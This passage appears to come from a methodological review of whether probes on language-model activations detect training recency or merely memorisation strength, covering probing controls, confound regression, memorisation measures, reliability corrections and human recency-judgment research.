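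This result concerns how well a linear map approximates a whole relation, though Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite it as a linear encoding of frequency. It supports the idea that repeated exposure shapes activations, but it does not show the direction that the strength-only account requires, with common facts at one end and rare facts at the other.

One result counts against a pure strength account. Merullo and colleagues used measures of how well the linear maps worked to estimate how often an answer appeared in pretraining, and about 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten. The model's accuracy and its probabilities for the correct answers, which are closer to strength, gave no meaningful signal about that frequency. Representations may therefore retain information about the number of exposures that cannot be inferred from current recall.

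Later work also distinguishes linearity from strength. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) compared 70 relations in 11 models. The more linearly readable a relation was before fine-tuning, the better a new relation built on it generalised afterwards. Neither recall nor pretraining frequency explained this association. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) found that linear maps work better when the relevant attribute is already prominent in the subject's representation, even after controlling for how common the answer is.

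### Comparing the two accounts

The table compares the strength-only account with one in which activations reflect only the time since an item's last exposure. Both accounts predict the table's result from the experiment that trained on different questions about the same person in different stages. The questions from the later stage were more recent and probably better retained, and mixed training would remove both differences.

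| Result | Predicted by strength? | Predicted by recency? |
|---|---|---|
| Centroids follow the training order | Yes | Yes |
| Recent stages are further apart | Yes | Only if older times are compressed |
| Probes work on unseen aliases | Yes | Yes |
| A re-exposed dataset becomes the most recent | Yes | Yes |
| Re-exposure can reverse the order of other datasets | No | No |
| Extra epochs move a dataset towards the recent end | Yes | No |
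| A 15-epoch stage stays behind the next stage | Only with heavy forgetting, diminishing returns or rising gains | Yes |
| The oldest data matches unseen data on one axis but not another | Only if activations follow a curve | No |
| Questions about the same person are weakly distinguishable until mixed training | Yes | Yes |
| A signal for whole aliases survives mixed training | No | No |

The shift after extra epochs is the clearest evidence that strength, or at least the amount of training, affects the axis. It does not rule out an effect of recency, because an axis that combined strength and recency would shift in the same way.

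## What standard probing controls check and what they leave open

Most controls for misleading probe results cannot distinguish recency from strength, because they neither hold strength equal nor adjust for differences in it. Under such a control, a signal that reflects only strength produces the same result as a genuine record of recency.

### Checking the probe

The simplest control is to shuffle the stage labels among the items and retrain the probe. Shuffled labels have no connection with the activations, so accuracy on held-out items should fall to 50%. If it doesn't, there is a fault in the procedure, such as the same items appearing in both the training and the test set. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran this check and found 50% accuracy. But shuffling breaks the labels' link with memorisation strength as well as with recency, so a probe that reads only strength would also pass.

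Shuffled labels should go through the same selection steps as the real ones, because picking the best of several layers raises the score even when there is no signal. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) reanalysed published best-layer scores for how clearly a model's activations indicate that it is being evaluated. Directions built from randomly shuffled labels reached 70% to 116% of the published values.

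Choosing the best of several probes is unlikely to explain the training-order results. The weakest important result is the 63% accuracy that remained after mixed training, for which the researchers plotted 12 combinations of layer and token. With about 1,070 held-out aliases from stages 1 and 6, a probe that guesses at random would average 50% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of 12 independent guessing probes would average only about 52.5%.

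Control tasks refine label shuffling. Hewitt and Liang introduced them in 2019 because a probe's accuracy depends on what the probe can learn as well as on what the representation encodes (Braun, 2026, *Excess Separability*). In a control task for grammar, each word gets an arbitrary label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

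For training order, a control task would assign each alias a random stage. No probe could predict the random stage of an unseen alias, so control accuracy would be 50%. The probe that distinguishes stages 1 and 6 with 91% accuracy would then have a selectivity of 41 points, but so would an equally accurate probe that detected only memorisation strength. Testing on held-out aliases rules out a probe that memorises individual aliases, but not one that detects strength.

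### Checking the model and the text

Another approach is to keep the probe and change the model. Krasheninnikov and colleagues applied their procedure to the original Llama model before any fine-tuning and to a model trained on mixed data from the start. Accuracy was 50% for both. The first result shows that the aliases did not already differ in a way a probe could detect, and the second that fine-tuning does not produce the signal unless the datasets come in sequence.

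However, neither the original model nor the mixed model separates recency from strength. Sequential training creates differences in both, and each control removes both together. The original model has no memory of any alias, and the mixed model was trained on every alias equally often over the same period.

Probes can also succeed because two groups of texts differ in wording. To check for this, researchers train a classifier on the text alone. Noël did this for 400 prompts that other researchers had used to study whether models register that they are being evaluated. A classifier using only the words in each prompt achieved an AUROC of 0.993. (AUROC is the probability that a random item from one group scores higher than a random item from the other, so guessing gives 0.5.) Words like "choice" distinguished the evaluation prompts. Braun describes a similar problem with tests for detecting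 a model's training data. Das and colleagues found that some of these tests take the texts the model was trained on from before a certain date and the other texts from after it, so a classifier can tell them apart by topic and style without using the model.

The training-order study avoids this problem because the aliases are random and all the prompts in each probing experiment use the same question. A text-only classifier should therefore score 50%. But this doesn't rule out memorisation strength as an explanation for the probe's accuracy, because strength depends on what happened in training and can't be detected from the text.

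### Including strength in the analysis

Conditional probing controls for a suspected confound by giving it to the probe as an input. *Beyond Decodability* notes that Hewitt and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 to control for correlated features. A researcher studying training order would train one probe to predict an item's training stage from its measured memorisation strength alone, and another to predict it from strength and activation together. If the second probe does better, the activation contains information about the stage that the strength measure lacks. If strength were measured perfectly, an activation that encoded only strength would not improve the prediction.

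The test works only if early and late items overlap in strength. If every late item is stronger than every early one, strength alone identifies the stage, and the activation cannot improve on it even if it contains an exact date. The measure of strength also has to be accurate, because an activation that reflects strength better than the measure does will improve the prediction without containing any record of time.

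*Beyond Decodability* proposes an encoding probe, which reverses ordinary probing by predicting activations from a list of features. The researcher then removes one feature and measures how much less of the variance in the activations is explained. In the text model BERT and in several speech models, removing grammatical features made the prediction worse even when information about the words remained, so grammar contributed something beyond its correlation with particular words. The method's results can also differ greatly from those of ordinary probing. In the top layers of a model fine-tuned for speech recognition, an ordinary probe could identify the speaker, but speaker identity explained very little of the activations.

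For training order, the features would include the training stage, measured memorisation strength and number of exposures. If leaving out the stage made predictions of the activations worse, the activations would contain some trace of the stage beyond the other features. Leaving it out could raise the unexplained share of variance by only about one percentage point, because differences between the stages account for so little of the variance of individual activations.

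The result also depends on how the researcher describes each feature. Six stage labels can fit any pattern across the stages, whereas a single number for strength can fit only a straight line. If strength affects activations along a curve, the stage labels will account for the part the line misses, and an effect of strength will look like an effect of recency. The prediction should therefore include several functions of strength, such as its logarithm and its square.

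Concept erasure changes the activations so that a linear probe can no longer decode a chosen property from them. A researcher could erase strength and test whether a new probe can still decode the stage. This test can also mislead when the activations vary nonlinearly with strength. Consider again the curved component M / (M + 0.1), with half of the strength M surviving each stage. Removing the part of that component that is linear in strength leaves 46% of its variance between the six stages. The gap between stages 1 and 4 shrinks by only a fifth, so a probe could still distinguish them even though the activations depend only on strength.

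Erasure can also remove too much. In the same example, strength correlates with the stage number at 0.91. If one component of the activation recorded the stage number exactly, erasing strength would remove 82% of that component's variance between stages. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the activation contained no record of recency.

### Intervening on the model

Causal interventions test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked models how much responsibility or blame a person deserved for a bad outcome. They trained probes for five relevant factors, such as intention and foreknowledge, and shifted the models' activations along each probe's direction. For comparison, they made equal-sized shifts along random directions and along directions from probes trained on shuffled labels.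 The factors influenced the models' judgements as psychological theory predicts.

A similar experiment could use the model that Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned to report an alias's training stage. If shifting the model's representation along the probe's direction changed its answer from A to B, the model would be using whatever that direction encodes. But the answer could change in the same way if the direction encoded memorisation strength rather than recency.

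Yu and colleagues also removed from each direction the part it shared with the other four. For a recency direction *w* and a strength direction *u*, this amounts to

v = w − u (u·w) / (u·u),

apart from a small constant that stabilises the calculation. The new direction is perpendicular to *u*, but it may still carry information about strength. The readings of two probes covary by *w*ᵀΣ*u*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and this can be large even when the directions are perpendicular.

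Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, give an example of a causal effect that does not identify its source. They selected a few neurons whose activity predicted whether a model's answer was false. Suppressing those neurons reduced accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons from the same layers reduced it to 48.2%. Yet across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had correlations above 0.7 with neurons outside the selection, so many other neurons carried much the same information.

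| Control | What a good result rules out | Would a strength-only signal pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Faults in the probing procedure | Yes |
| Control task and selectivity | A probe that succeeds by memorising labels | Yes |
| Held-out aliases | A probe that memorises individual aliases | Yes |
| Model before fine-tuning | Differences that existed before training | Yes |
| Model trained in mixed order | A signal that arises without sequential training | Yes |
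| Text-only classifier | Differences in wording | Yes |
| Conditional probing | Strength, if early and late items overlap | Only if the measure of strength is poor |
| Encoding probe | Strength, in the form the researcher includes | If the measure is poor or misses a curve |
| Concept erasure | Linear effects of strength | If the measure is poor or the effect is curved |
| Causal intervention | Information that the model does not use | Yes, if the model uses strength |

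### Balancing in the training-order study

Krasheninnikov and colleagues came closest to testing for memorisation strength when they balanced early and late aliases on surface statistics, summary numbers used as proxies for a suspected confound. They used a model fine-tuned in two stages of 8,000 aliases each, and trained the probe on 6,400 aliases from each stage.

Six of the statistics describe the activation: its L2 norm, its largest entry, and the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of its entries. Another seven describe the logits: their maximum, the logarithm of their summed exponentials, their mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis, and the entropy of the resulting probabilities. Low entropy indicates confidence, because it means the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens.

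The researchers balanced each group of statistics separately. They divided the range of every statistic into bins, from 5 to 75 in different runs, and discarded aliases until each combination of bins held equal numbers of early and late ones. They then trained a new probe on the remaining aliases and compared it with a probe trained on a random sample of the same size. Balancing the activation statistics reduced accuracy more than random removal did at only about two of the last ten tokens. Balancing the logit statistics had a larger effect at the same two tokens.

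A simpler comparison also makes it unlikely that activation size explains the signal. At one token, the average size was 11.31 for both early and late aliases, yet the probe was about 70% accurate. At the last token, activations for late aliases were 4.5% larger on average, but a classifier using size alone would be right only about 62% of the time, assuming the sizes in each group follow a normal distribution.

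The balancing is much weaker evidence against strength. With 15 bins for each of six statistics, there are 15⁶, or about 11.4 million, cells for only 12,800 aliases. If the aliases were spread evenly, only about four pairs of early and late aliases would share a cell. They actually cluster, partly because the statistics overlap. For instance, the mean and standard deviation of the entries together determine the L2 norm. But fine bins still leave few matched aliases, while coarse bins leave differences within each cell.

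The researchers also don't make clear what they did with cells that contained aliases from only one stage. In the main text, they describe equal counts from both stages in every cell, which would leave these cells empty. In the appendix, they say they balanced only within cells containing both stages, which could mean they left the others alone. They probably emptied the one-stage cells, since the plotted distributions become much more similar after balancing. If they didn't, much of the training data may have remained unbalanced.

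A more serious problem is that they balanced only the probe's training data and scored every probe on the same unbalanced test set. Suppose that activations reflect only strength, and that balancing removes half the difference in strength between the stages. The probe can still learn the direction of strength from the remaining half, and it scores about as well as before because the test set keeps the full difference. If it scores 90% on that test set, it would score about 74% on one balanced the same way as the training data. Comparing the probes' scores would therefore reveal a strength-only signal only if balancing removed nearly all the difference in strength.

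That is doubtful, because none of the 13 statistics measures how well the model recalls what it learned about an alias. The obvious measure is the probability the model gives to a trained answer, such as "1st century BC" for the birth date of "sjdhf". The logit statistics describe the model's prediction after a question it never trained on, such as "What does sjdhf mean?" A model can be confident in that prediction without remembering any of the facts it learned about the alias.

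Additional runs balanced on some better proxies. Balancing on the probabilities of earlier tokens made little difference at most positions, though these probabilities partly reflect how well the model has memorised the alias itself. The researchers also had the model generate 20 continuations from each position and balanced on how varied and uncertain these were. This reduced accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, so something related to confidence seems to contribute to the signal. Like the earlier runs, these did not include the trained answers.

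In their ICLR abstract, Krasheninnikov and colleagues nevertheless state that the signal does not seem attributable to simple differences in "losses". In the introduction to the September 2025 version, they specify training and validation loss. The listed statistics support this claim for the prompt tokens, but not for the answers the model was trained to give.

### Discarding items or regressing out strength

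Balancing the test set as well would remove the difference in strength from the score, but it carries its own risk. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) examined this problem in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*. They trained a classifier to tell men from women using brain scans of 217 people. Men have larger brains on average, so the classifier might be detecting only size. Brain size alone predicted gender with a score of about 0.8 out of 1.

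They first discarded people until brain size and gender were nearly uncorrelated, which removed 40% to 46% of the sample. Performance often rose when it should have dropped. In a simulated example chosen to show the effect clearly, accuracy went from 59% to 80%. Discarding cases had made the test easier, because the classifier was wrong about 75% of the discarded cases and only 20% of the retained ones. The training-order study avoided this bias by leaving its test set intact, but that also left the difference in strength in place.

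Confound regression keeps every item. For each entry *X* of the activation, the researcher fits a straight line that predicts it from the confound *C*, and subtracts the prediction:

X_corrected = X − βC.

When Snoek and colleagues regressed the confound out of the features on the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, performance fell below chance in many of their analyses. In an extreme simulation with 1,000 features of pure noise and a confound perfectly correlated with the target, the classifier got every case wrong. The regression had forced each feature's correlation with the target to zero across the whole dataset, so any feature that correlated positively with the target in the training set had to correlate negatively in the test set. The rule the classifier learned in training therefore gave the wrong answer on the test set.

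The remedy is to estimate β from the training set alone and apply it to both the training and test sets. On pure noise, this gave chance performance. On the brain scans, the score fell from as much as 0.85, but only to about 0.7, so the classifier was using more than brain size. According to the 2019 journal version, this form of regression is the only method tested that appears to control properly for confounds.

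A researcher could regress measured strength out of the activations in the same way, which would be safer than discarding items. But the regression removes only linear effects of strength, and like erasure, it can also remove a real recency signal that correlates with strength. A useful first step is to predict the stage from measured strength alone, as Snoek and colleagues did with brain size. If strength alone predicts the stage nearly as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is not evidence for recency.

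### Uncertain corrections and changing prompts

Any correction also has its own error, and Braun shows how much that error can matter. Braun tried to detect contamination, where a model's training data includes questions from a benchmark later used to test it. A probe separated suspect questions from reference questions, and Braun corrected the probe's accuracy for surface differences between the two sets.

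One result appeared significant (p = 0.0075). But when Braun re-estimated the correction with different random splits, it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the results from shuffled labels. Accounting for that variation raised the p-value to 0.0745, and none of the tests showed contamination. Earlier simulations had not revealed the problem because they corrected for the variable that caused the differences, while real text offered only a proxy. Measured strength is also a proxy, so a training-order study that corrects for it should repeat the entire correction on resampled data and include the resulting variation in its uncertainty estimates.

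Methods from contamination research cannot simply be transferred to recency, because contamination probes are meant to detect memorisation, which is a confound when probing for recency. Snoek and colleagues note that what one researcher wants to measure can be a confound for another.

Results also vary with the wording of the prompt. Noël used 36 combinations of wording around identical tasks to look for a direction that indicates whether a model registers being evaluated. Directions found with the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions found with different wording. In one family of four models, the score rose with model size under 21 of the 36 combinations and fell under the other 15.

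Training-order probes may be less sensitive to wording, because their labels come from the training history rather than the prompts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared probes from two fine-tuning runs with different aliases and test questions. The similarities between the probes were well above zero, but they were near zero when the labels for one of the runs were random. The probes for the two questions therefore detect at least part of the same signal.

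Prompt wording matters more if a researcher wants to show that recency and strength have separate directions. Suppose the recency direction comes from asking what an alias means, and the strength direction from asking when the person was born. The two directions could then have low similarity just because the questions differ. Both directions should come from the same prompts, and the comparison should be repeated with several prompts.

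### Assigning histories before training

Braun requires that, without contamination, nobody be able to tell from an item's text which of the two groups it belongs to. Only random assignment before training guarantees this. The training-order study meets this requirement by using random aliases, so early and late aliases are comparable before training. Training then makes them differ in both recency and strength.

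Better probes and cleaner text therefore cannot resolve the ambiguity. Statistical correction can help only where early and late items overlap in memorisation strength, and an ordinary sequential run may produce little overlap. A researcher who controls the training can create overlap by randomly assigning aliases to different training histories that leave them about equally strong. The researcher can then keep every alias in the analysis, which avoids the bias of discarding difficult cases. To choose the numbers of exposures and confirm that they made the aliases about equally strong, the researcher needs a good measure of how well the model retains each item.

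## Measuring how strongly a model has memorised an item

A researcher can set exactly how many times a model trains on an item, but has to measure what the model retains at test. Retention depends on the number of exposures, when they happened, what the model trained on afterwards and the model itself.

### One dose, different outcomes

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, added texts such as book passages and biographies to the pretraining data of otherwise ordinary models. They randomly chose how many times each text appeared, from 0 to 256. In six extra runs of a one-billion-parameter model, they confined the copies to one half or one quarter of training. The final model had not memorised the texts when all the copies came in the first quarter, but it memorised more when they came in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run.

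The outcome also depends on the model. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a mixture of mathematical tasks. They supplied the examples of one rare task in bursts separated by long gaps, keeping its overall frequency constant. Narrow networks lost what they had learned before the next burst, while wide ones retained and built on it.

A probe experiment needs both the outcome, to check whether two groups of items are equally well memorised, and the dose, to check whether the model saw them equally often. A probe might detect a difference in the number of exposures even when the groups are equally well memorised, as Merullo and colleagues' frequency estimates suggest.

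### Log-probability and extraction

The simplest measure of strength is the log-probability of the trained answer. For a question *q* and an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, it is

log p(y | q) = Σ log p(y_t | q, y₁, …, y_(t−1)).

The probability a model assigns to the correct answer takes little compute to measure and is sensitive to small differences, but a high value may only reflect an easy guess. A model that has learned that most people in a dataset were politicians will give "politician" a high probability even for an alias it has never seen.

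Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, compared the correct answer only with other answers that fit the question, eight in all. If *p̃* is the correct answer's share of their combined probability, the measure is the log-odds

L = log(p̃ / (1 − p̃)).

Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.02 and the other seven together have 0.06. The correct answer's share is 0.25, twice the chance level, although its raw probability is low. A change in how the model words its answers tends to affect all eight probabilities alike, so it largely cancels out of the share. The log-odds still depend on the prompt and can be higher for an answer that is common in the dataset.

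Extraction is a stricter test. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, use a standard definition, in which a model has memorised a training sequence of *n* tokens if it reproduces the rest exactly from the first *k*:

E = 1 if the output after x₁…x_k is x_(k+1)…x_n, and 0 otherwise.

The model must choose its most probable token at every step, and a single wrong token makes the whole sequence count as a failure. If a model gets each of 32 tokens right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it completes only 72% of the sequences.

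Extraction results are hard to replicate. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, sampled from a published list of sequences that Pythia models had memorised, and could not confirm 10–20% of the sample. They suspect that tiny numerical differences in hardware and software caused the mismatch. The prompt's position also matters, and *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that recall drops sharply when the prefix comes later in the context.

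Extraction also misses weak memorisation. In one of the *Hubble* models, training on four copies of a Wikipedia passage had a detectable effect on the loss, but a test of verbatim recall showed no effect until 16 copies.

### Gain over an untrained model

To separate memory from guessing, a researcher can compare the model with one that never trained on the item. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applied this idea by training models with and without each example:

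mem(x) = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, point out that such an average describes a type of model rather than the particular one under study. They instead estimate the gain within a single training run, using items the model never trained on as a baseline:

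gain = (change in average score on trained items) − (change in average score on untrained items).

Both changes in log-probability are measured from just before the model trained on the items to the time of the test. Suppose the log-probability of the trained answers rises by 4.5 nats (units of natural logarithm), from −6 to −1.5. For held-out aliases, it rises by 1.5 nats, from −6 to −4.5, because the model has learned what answers usually look like. The gain from training on the items themselves is then 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 nats.

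The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without training on the items, which random assignment of aliases makes plausible. But it gives a gain only for a group. For a single item, a researcher can subtract the log-probability under a reference model with less exposure to it:

excess = log p_model(x) − log p_reference(x).

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this excess identifies the tokens that benefit most from training on a text. It identified them with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.48 for the model's own confidence, which is no better than guessing. This is another reason to doubt that balancing on output confidence, as in the training-order study, controls for memorisation strength.

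### Facts that are stored but not produced

All these measures rely on what a model outputs for a given prompt, so they can miss what it has memorised. In *Hubble*, models trained on chats in which each username belonged to someone with a particular persona. When the models were given a username and asked for the persona, their accuracy was close to chance. When they were given the persona and asked for the username, one model chose correctly among ten candidates for 34% of the chats it had seen 64 times. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, found that models could later recall sequences they seemed to have forgotten, without training on them again.

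Relearning speed can reveal some of this hidden retention. Zhou taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. In the control condition, the model trained on the same name and the same answer, but never together. After both versions had trained on other facts, Zhou retrained each on the original fact. If L(u) is the log-odds after *u* retraining steps, the gain is L(u) − L(0), which Zhou averaged over 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. The savings are

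S = average gain for learned facts − average gain for control facts.

After 100 steps of other training, savings averaged 0.177 nats and were positive in all three runs. By a rougher estimate, relearning a fact took about 18% fewer steps than learning a new one. Savings stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 nats from step 50 to step 250, while the learned facts' advantage in log-odds fell and then partly recovered.

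The learned facts still had an advantage of about 0.4 nats before retraining, so they had not been completely forgotten, but savings remained positive after Zhou adjusted for that difference. Training on a wrong answer to the same question gave no advantage over the control, so practice with the question alone probably does not explain the result.

Two groups of items can have equal log-probabilities but differ in hidden retention. If activations reflect that difference, a probe that detects only strength could appear to detect recency. Measuring savings as well would help rule this out. However, every item needs its own retraining run from a fresh copy of the model, and the savings effect is small.

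*Lost but not erased* (2026) applies the same idea to an entire language. The researchers measured how many steps speech models needed to regain a set accuracy in a language they had trained on earlier. They also swapped layers between models to find which layers made relearning faster.

### What strength reveals about training order

How strongly a model has memorised a text often indicates when it was trained on that text. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to texts correlate with the order in which it saw them in training. Subtracting each text's log-probability under an independent reference model reduces noise and cuts the amount of text needed by about a factor of ten. The correlation is close to zero when the probabilities come from an independently trained model instead, so the signal does not come from the texts themselves.

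Kuditipudi and colleagues also trained small models for up to ten epochs, shuffling the data each time. The final log-probabilities still correlated with the order of the data in many earlier epochs. Memorisation strength can therefore reflect when the model saw an item in earlier exposures, as well as when it last saw it.

Lesci and colleagues found that training on a batch gave the Pythia models a larger immediate gain early in the run, when the learning rate was high. But by the end of the first epoch, the models had memorised the most recent batches best. The ranking of batches by strength just after exposure was therefore almost the reverse of the ranking at the final test. A researcher should measure strength in the same finished model that supplies the activations, rather than after each stage.

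*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* (ICLR 2026) follows OLMo-2 13B through pretraining. Memorisation increased with repetition, but data from the final cooldown phase was much easier to extract than earlier data despite fewer exposures. Recency may not be the only reason, because the learning rate and the mix of data also change in a cooldown. The study also found that averaging the weights of several models often made text easier to extract than it was from any one of them, although the loss suggested less overfitting, a difference that a single measure of strength would have missed.

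Recency is not the only influence on what a model retains. Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, conclude that patterns in the data also drive memorisation. Eichin and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why some items last longer than others. They express the effect of one component of a training update on an item's loss as

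change in loss = −|Φ| × |u| × cos(Φ, u),

where Φ is the gradient of the item's loss, averaged along the step, and *u* is the component that the optimiser subtracts from the weights. The item's loss falls if the two vectors point in similar directions and rises if they point in opposite ones.

One study compared memorised sequences that appeared more than five times in the Pythia training data with those that appeared at most five times. Updates from other data tended to raise the loss on the frequent sequences, which apparently needed repetition to stay memorised, but had little effect on the rare ones. The analysis covers only 32 sequences of each kind per model and simulates updates at saved checkpoints. Still, it suggests that forgetting rates can differ greatly between items, so two items seen equally often and equally long ago may not be memorised equally strongly.

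### Changing strength without changing the dose

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, vary the pressure to memorise while keeping exposure fixed. They train with a combination of two losses:

loss = (1 − α) × standard loss + α × sharpened loss.

The sharpened loss divides the logits by 0.1 before converting them into probabilities, which makes every gap between logits ten times as wide and pushes the model towards confident recall. As α increased from 0 to 1, accuracy on benchmark questions included in training rose for all 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy on other questions stayed roughly the same.

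A probe experiment could use this method to vary strength among items with the same dose and recency. Raising α for some items changes their strength but not their dose, whereas training on them for more epochs changes both. If a probe then predicted that the high-α items were more recent, exposure count could not explain the error.

Zhang and Emami used a single α for each model, so the researcher would have to adapt the method to set α separately for each item. The sharpened loss also directly rewards large gaps between logits, so it may increase confidence more than lasting retention. Relearning speed would be a useful check on this.

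### Why adjusting for measured strength can fail

Even a good measure of strength contains error, so adjusting for that measure can leave a false recency effect. Suppose a probe's output *P* depends only on true strength *S*, and *S* has a correlation of −0.8 with lag, the distance between an item's last exposure and the test. The researcher cannot observe *S* but has a measurement *M* with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that real differences in strength account for 70% of the variance in *M* and random error accounts for the rest.

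If the probe reads strength perfectly and the error is unrelated to lag, the correlations are

r(P, lag) = −0.8

r(P, M) = √0.7 = 0.837

r(M, lag) = −0.8 × 0.837 = −0.669.

The partial correlation is what remains between the probe and lag after removing everything that *M* predicts linearly in either:

[r(P, lag) − r(P, M) × r(M, lag)] / √([1 − r(P, M)²] × [1 − r(M, lag)²])

= (−0.8 + 0.56) / √(0.3 × 0.552)

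= −0.59.

The probe contains no information about lag beyond strength, yet a substantial correlation remains. Adjusting for *M* removes only the part of strength that *M* captures, and the remaining part still varies with lag. For a reliability *R* and a correlation *ρ* between strength and lag, the calculation simplifies to

ρ × √[(1 − R) / (1 − Rρ²)].

| Reliability of the strength measure | False partial correlation if ρ = −0.8 | If ρ = −0.4 | If ρ = −0.1 |
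|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.29 | −0.07 |
| 0.7 | −0.59 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | −0.39 | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| 0.99 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.01 |

A noisier probe would show a smaller false effect. If the probe's output also had a reliability of 0.7 as a measure of strength, the partial correlation would be −0.38 instead of −0.59.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that larger samples make such false findings more likely, because even a small leftover effect can then reach significance. With 1,000 test items and a reliability of 0.99, the false correlation of −0.13 would still be more than four standard errors from zero.

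Reliability is also easy to overestimate. A model gives nearly the same log-probability each time it receives the same prompt, so repeating the prompt makes the measurement look almost perfectly reliable. Researchers can see the relevant error by changing the wording or asking about another fact the model learned about the same alias.

### Several measures and experimental control

Combining measures helps if their errors are independent. The average of three measures, each with a reliability of 0.7, has a reliability of 0.875, which reduces the false correlation in the example from −0.59 to −0.43. Averaging ten such measures reduces it to −0.26.

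A better use of several measures is to estimate the error and correct for it. If two equally reliable measures have independent errors, the correlation between them estimates their reliability *R*. A probe that detects only strength should then satisfy

r(P, lag) = r(P, M) × r(M, lag) / R.

In the example, the right-hand side is −0.56 / 0.7 = −0.8, which equals the observed correlation, so the example shows no sign of recency. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which build such corrections into the analysis. But the correction depends on an accurate estimate of reliability. If the researcher believed that *R* was 0.8, the predicted correlation would be −0.7, and its difference from the observed −0.8 would look like a recency effect. Researchers can easily overestimate *R* in this way when their measures miss the same facts. For example, log-probability and extraction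 under the same prompt may agree closely while both miss facts that the model stores but does not produce.

Experimental control is safer because it reduces *ρ* itself. If the researcher chooses training histories that make true strength unrelated to lag, the false partial correlation is zero at any reliability of the measure. If a correlation of −0.1 remains, the false partial correlation is only −0.05 when the measure's reliability is 0.7.

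Selecting old and new items with the same *measured* strength does not give them the same true strength. The matched items score high for the weaker group and low for the stronger one, so measurement error tends to have raised the weaker group's scores and lowered the stronger group's. In the example, if strength is normally distributed with the same spread at every lag, 54% of the original difference in true strength would remain after matching.

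Randomly assigning items to training histories avoids this problem if the researcher first adjusts the doses in pilot runs until the groups have equal average strength. Averaging over 500 items reduces random measurement error by a factor of about 22. Averaging does not remove a bias that affects one group more than another, so the groups should match on several measures, including relearning speed.

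Zhou planned to treat two histories as equivalent if the distance between the models' answer distributions was below 0.03, but models with the same history and different random seeds were about 0.04 apart. A researcher should therefore repeat each history with several seeds before deciding how close two strengths must be to count as equal.

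## Crossing recency with amount of exposure

A researcher who can measure strength can also vary it while holding recency fixed. Psychologists did this with people to find out whether judgments of recency depend on strength. The same design can show how much a probe depends on strength.

### Judging age from strength

The psychologist Hinrichs proposed in 1970 that people judge how long ago they saw something from the strength of the memory. *An Investigation into the Memory Processes that Underlie Judgements of Recency* (Margrove, 2009) explains that, in this theory, seeing an item again reactivates its memory trace, and the amount of activity indicates the trace's strength. Strength declines as the memory ages, because later items interfere with it and reactivation becomes less efficient. The person also needs a rule for converting strength into an estimate of how long ago they saw the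 item.

The rule is a set of cut-offs. Suppose the possible answers are 5, 15 and 25 intervening items. A person with cut-offs c₁ > c₂ and a memory of strength S answers

- 5 if S > c₁
- 15 if c₂ < S ≤ c₁
- 25 if S ≤ c₂.

Hinrichs considered several ways people might set the cut-offs. They might compare the item with other items, compare its present strength with its strength when they first saw it, or use one fixed scale for everything.

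The rule can reproduce real judgments fairly well. In *Retrieval Processes Supporting Judgments of Recency*, Grove and Wilding analysed data from 36 people who went through long lists of words, most of which appeared twice. For each word, participants said whether it had appeared before and, if so, whether 5, 15 or 25 words had intervened. The table shows the percentage of times they gave each answer for words they recognised. The predictions assume strengths with means of 0.83, −0.22 and −0.76 at lags of 5, 15 and 25 words and a standard deviation of 1, with cut-offs at 0.77 and −0.77.

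| Answer | Lag 5: observed (predicted) | Lag 15: observed (predicted) | Lag 25: observed (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57 (52) | 14 (16) | 6 (6) |
| 15 | 36 (42) | 60 (55) | 45 (44) |
| 25 | 7 (5) | 26 (29) | 48 (50) |

However, the fit is not evidence for strength, because only lag varied. The predictions would be the same if S were a blurred record of the date. The theory makes a distinctive prediction only when strength and lag vary separately. At a fixed lag, anything that strengthens a memory should make the item seem more recent. Two items of equal strength should seem equally recent, no matter how much their ages differ.

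### Changing strength at a fixed lag

Hintzman tested the first of these predictions in experiments published in 2003 and 2005, using a task that Yntema and Trask had introduced in 1963. People see one long list, often of several hundred items, in which items reappear after various lags. Each time they recognise an item, they judge how many other items have appeared since they last saw it. The list has no breaks, so people can't work out how long ago they saw an item by remembering, for example, that it came from the first of two lists.

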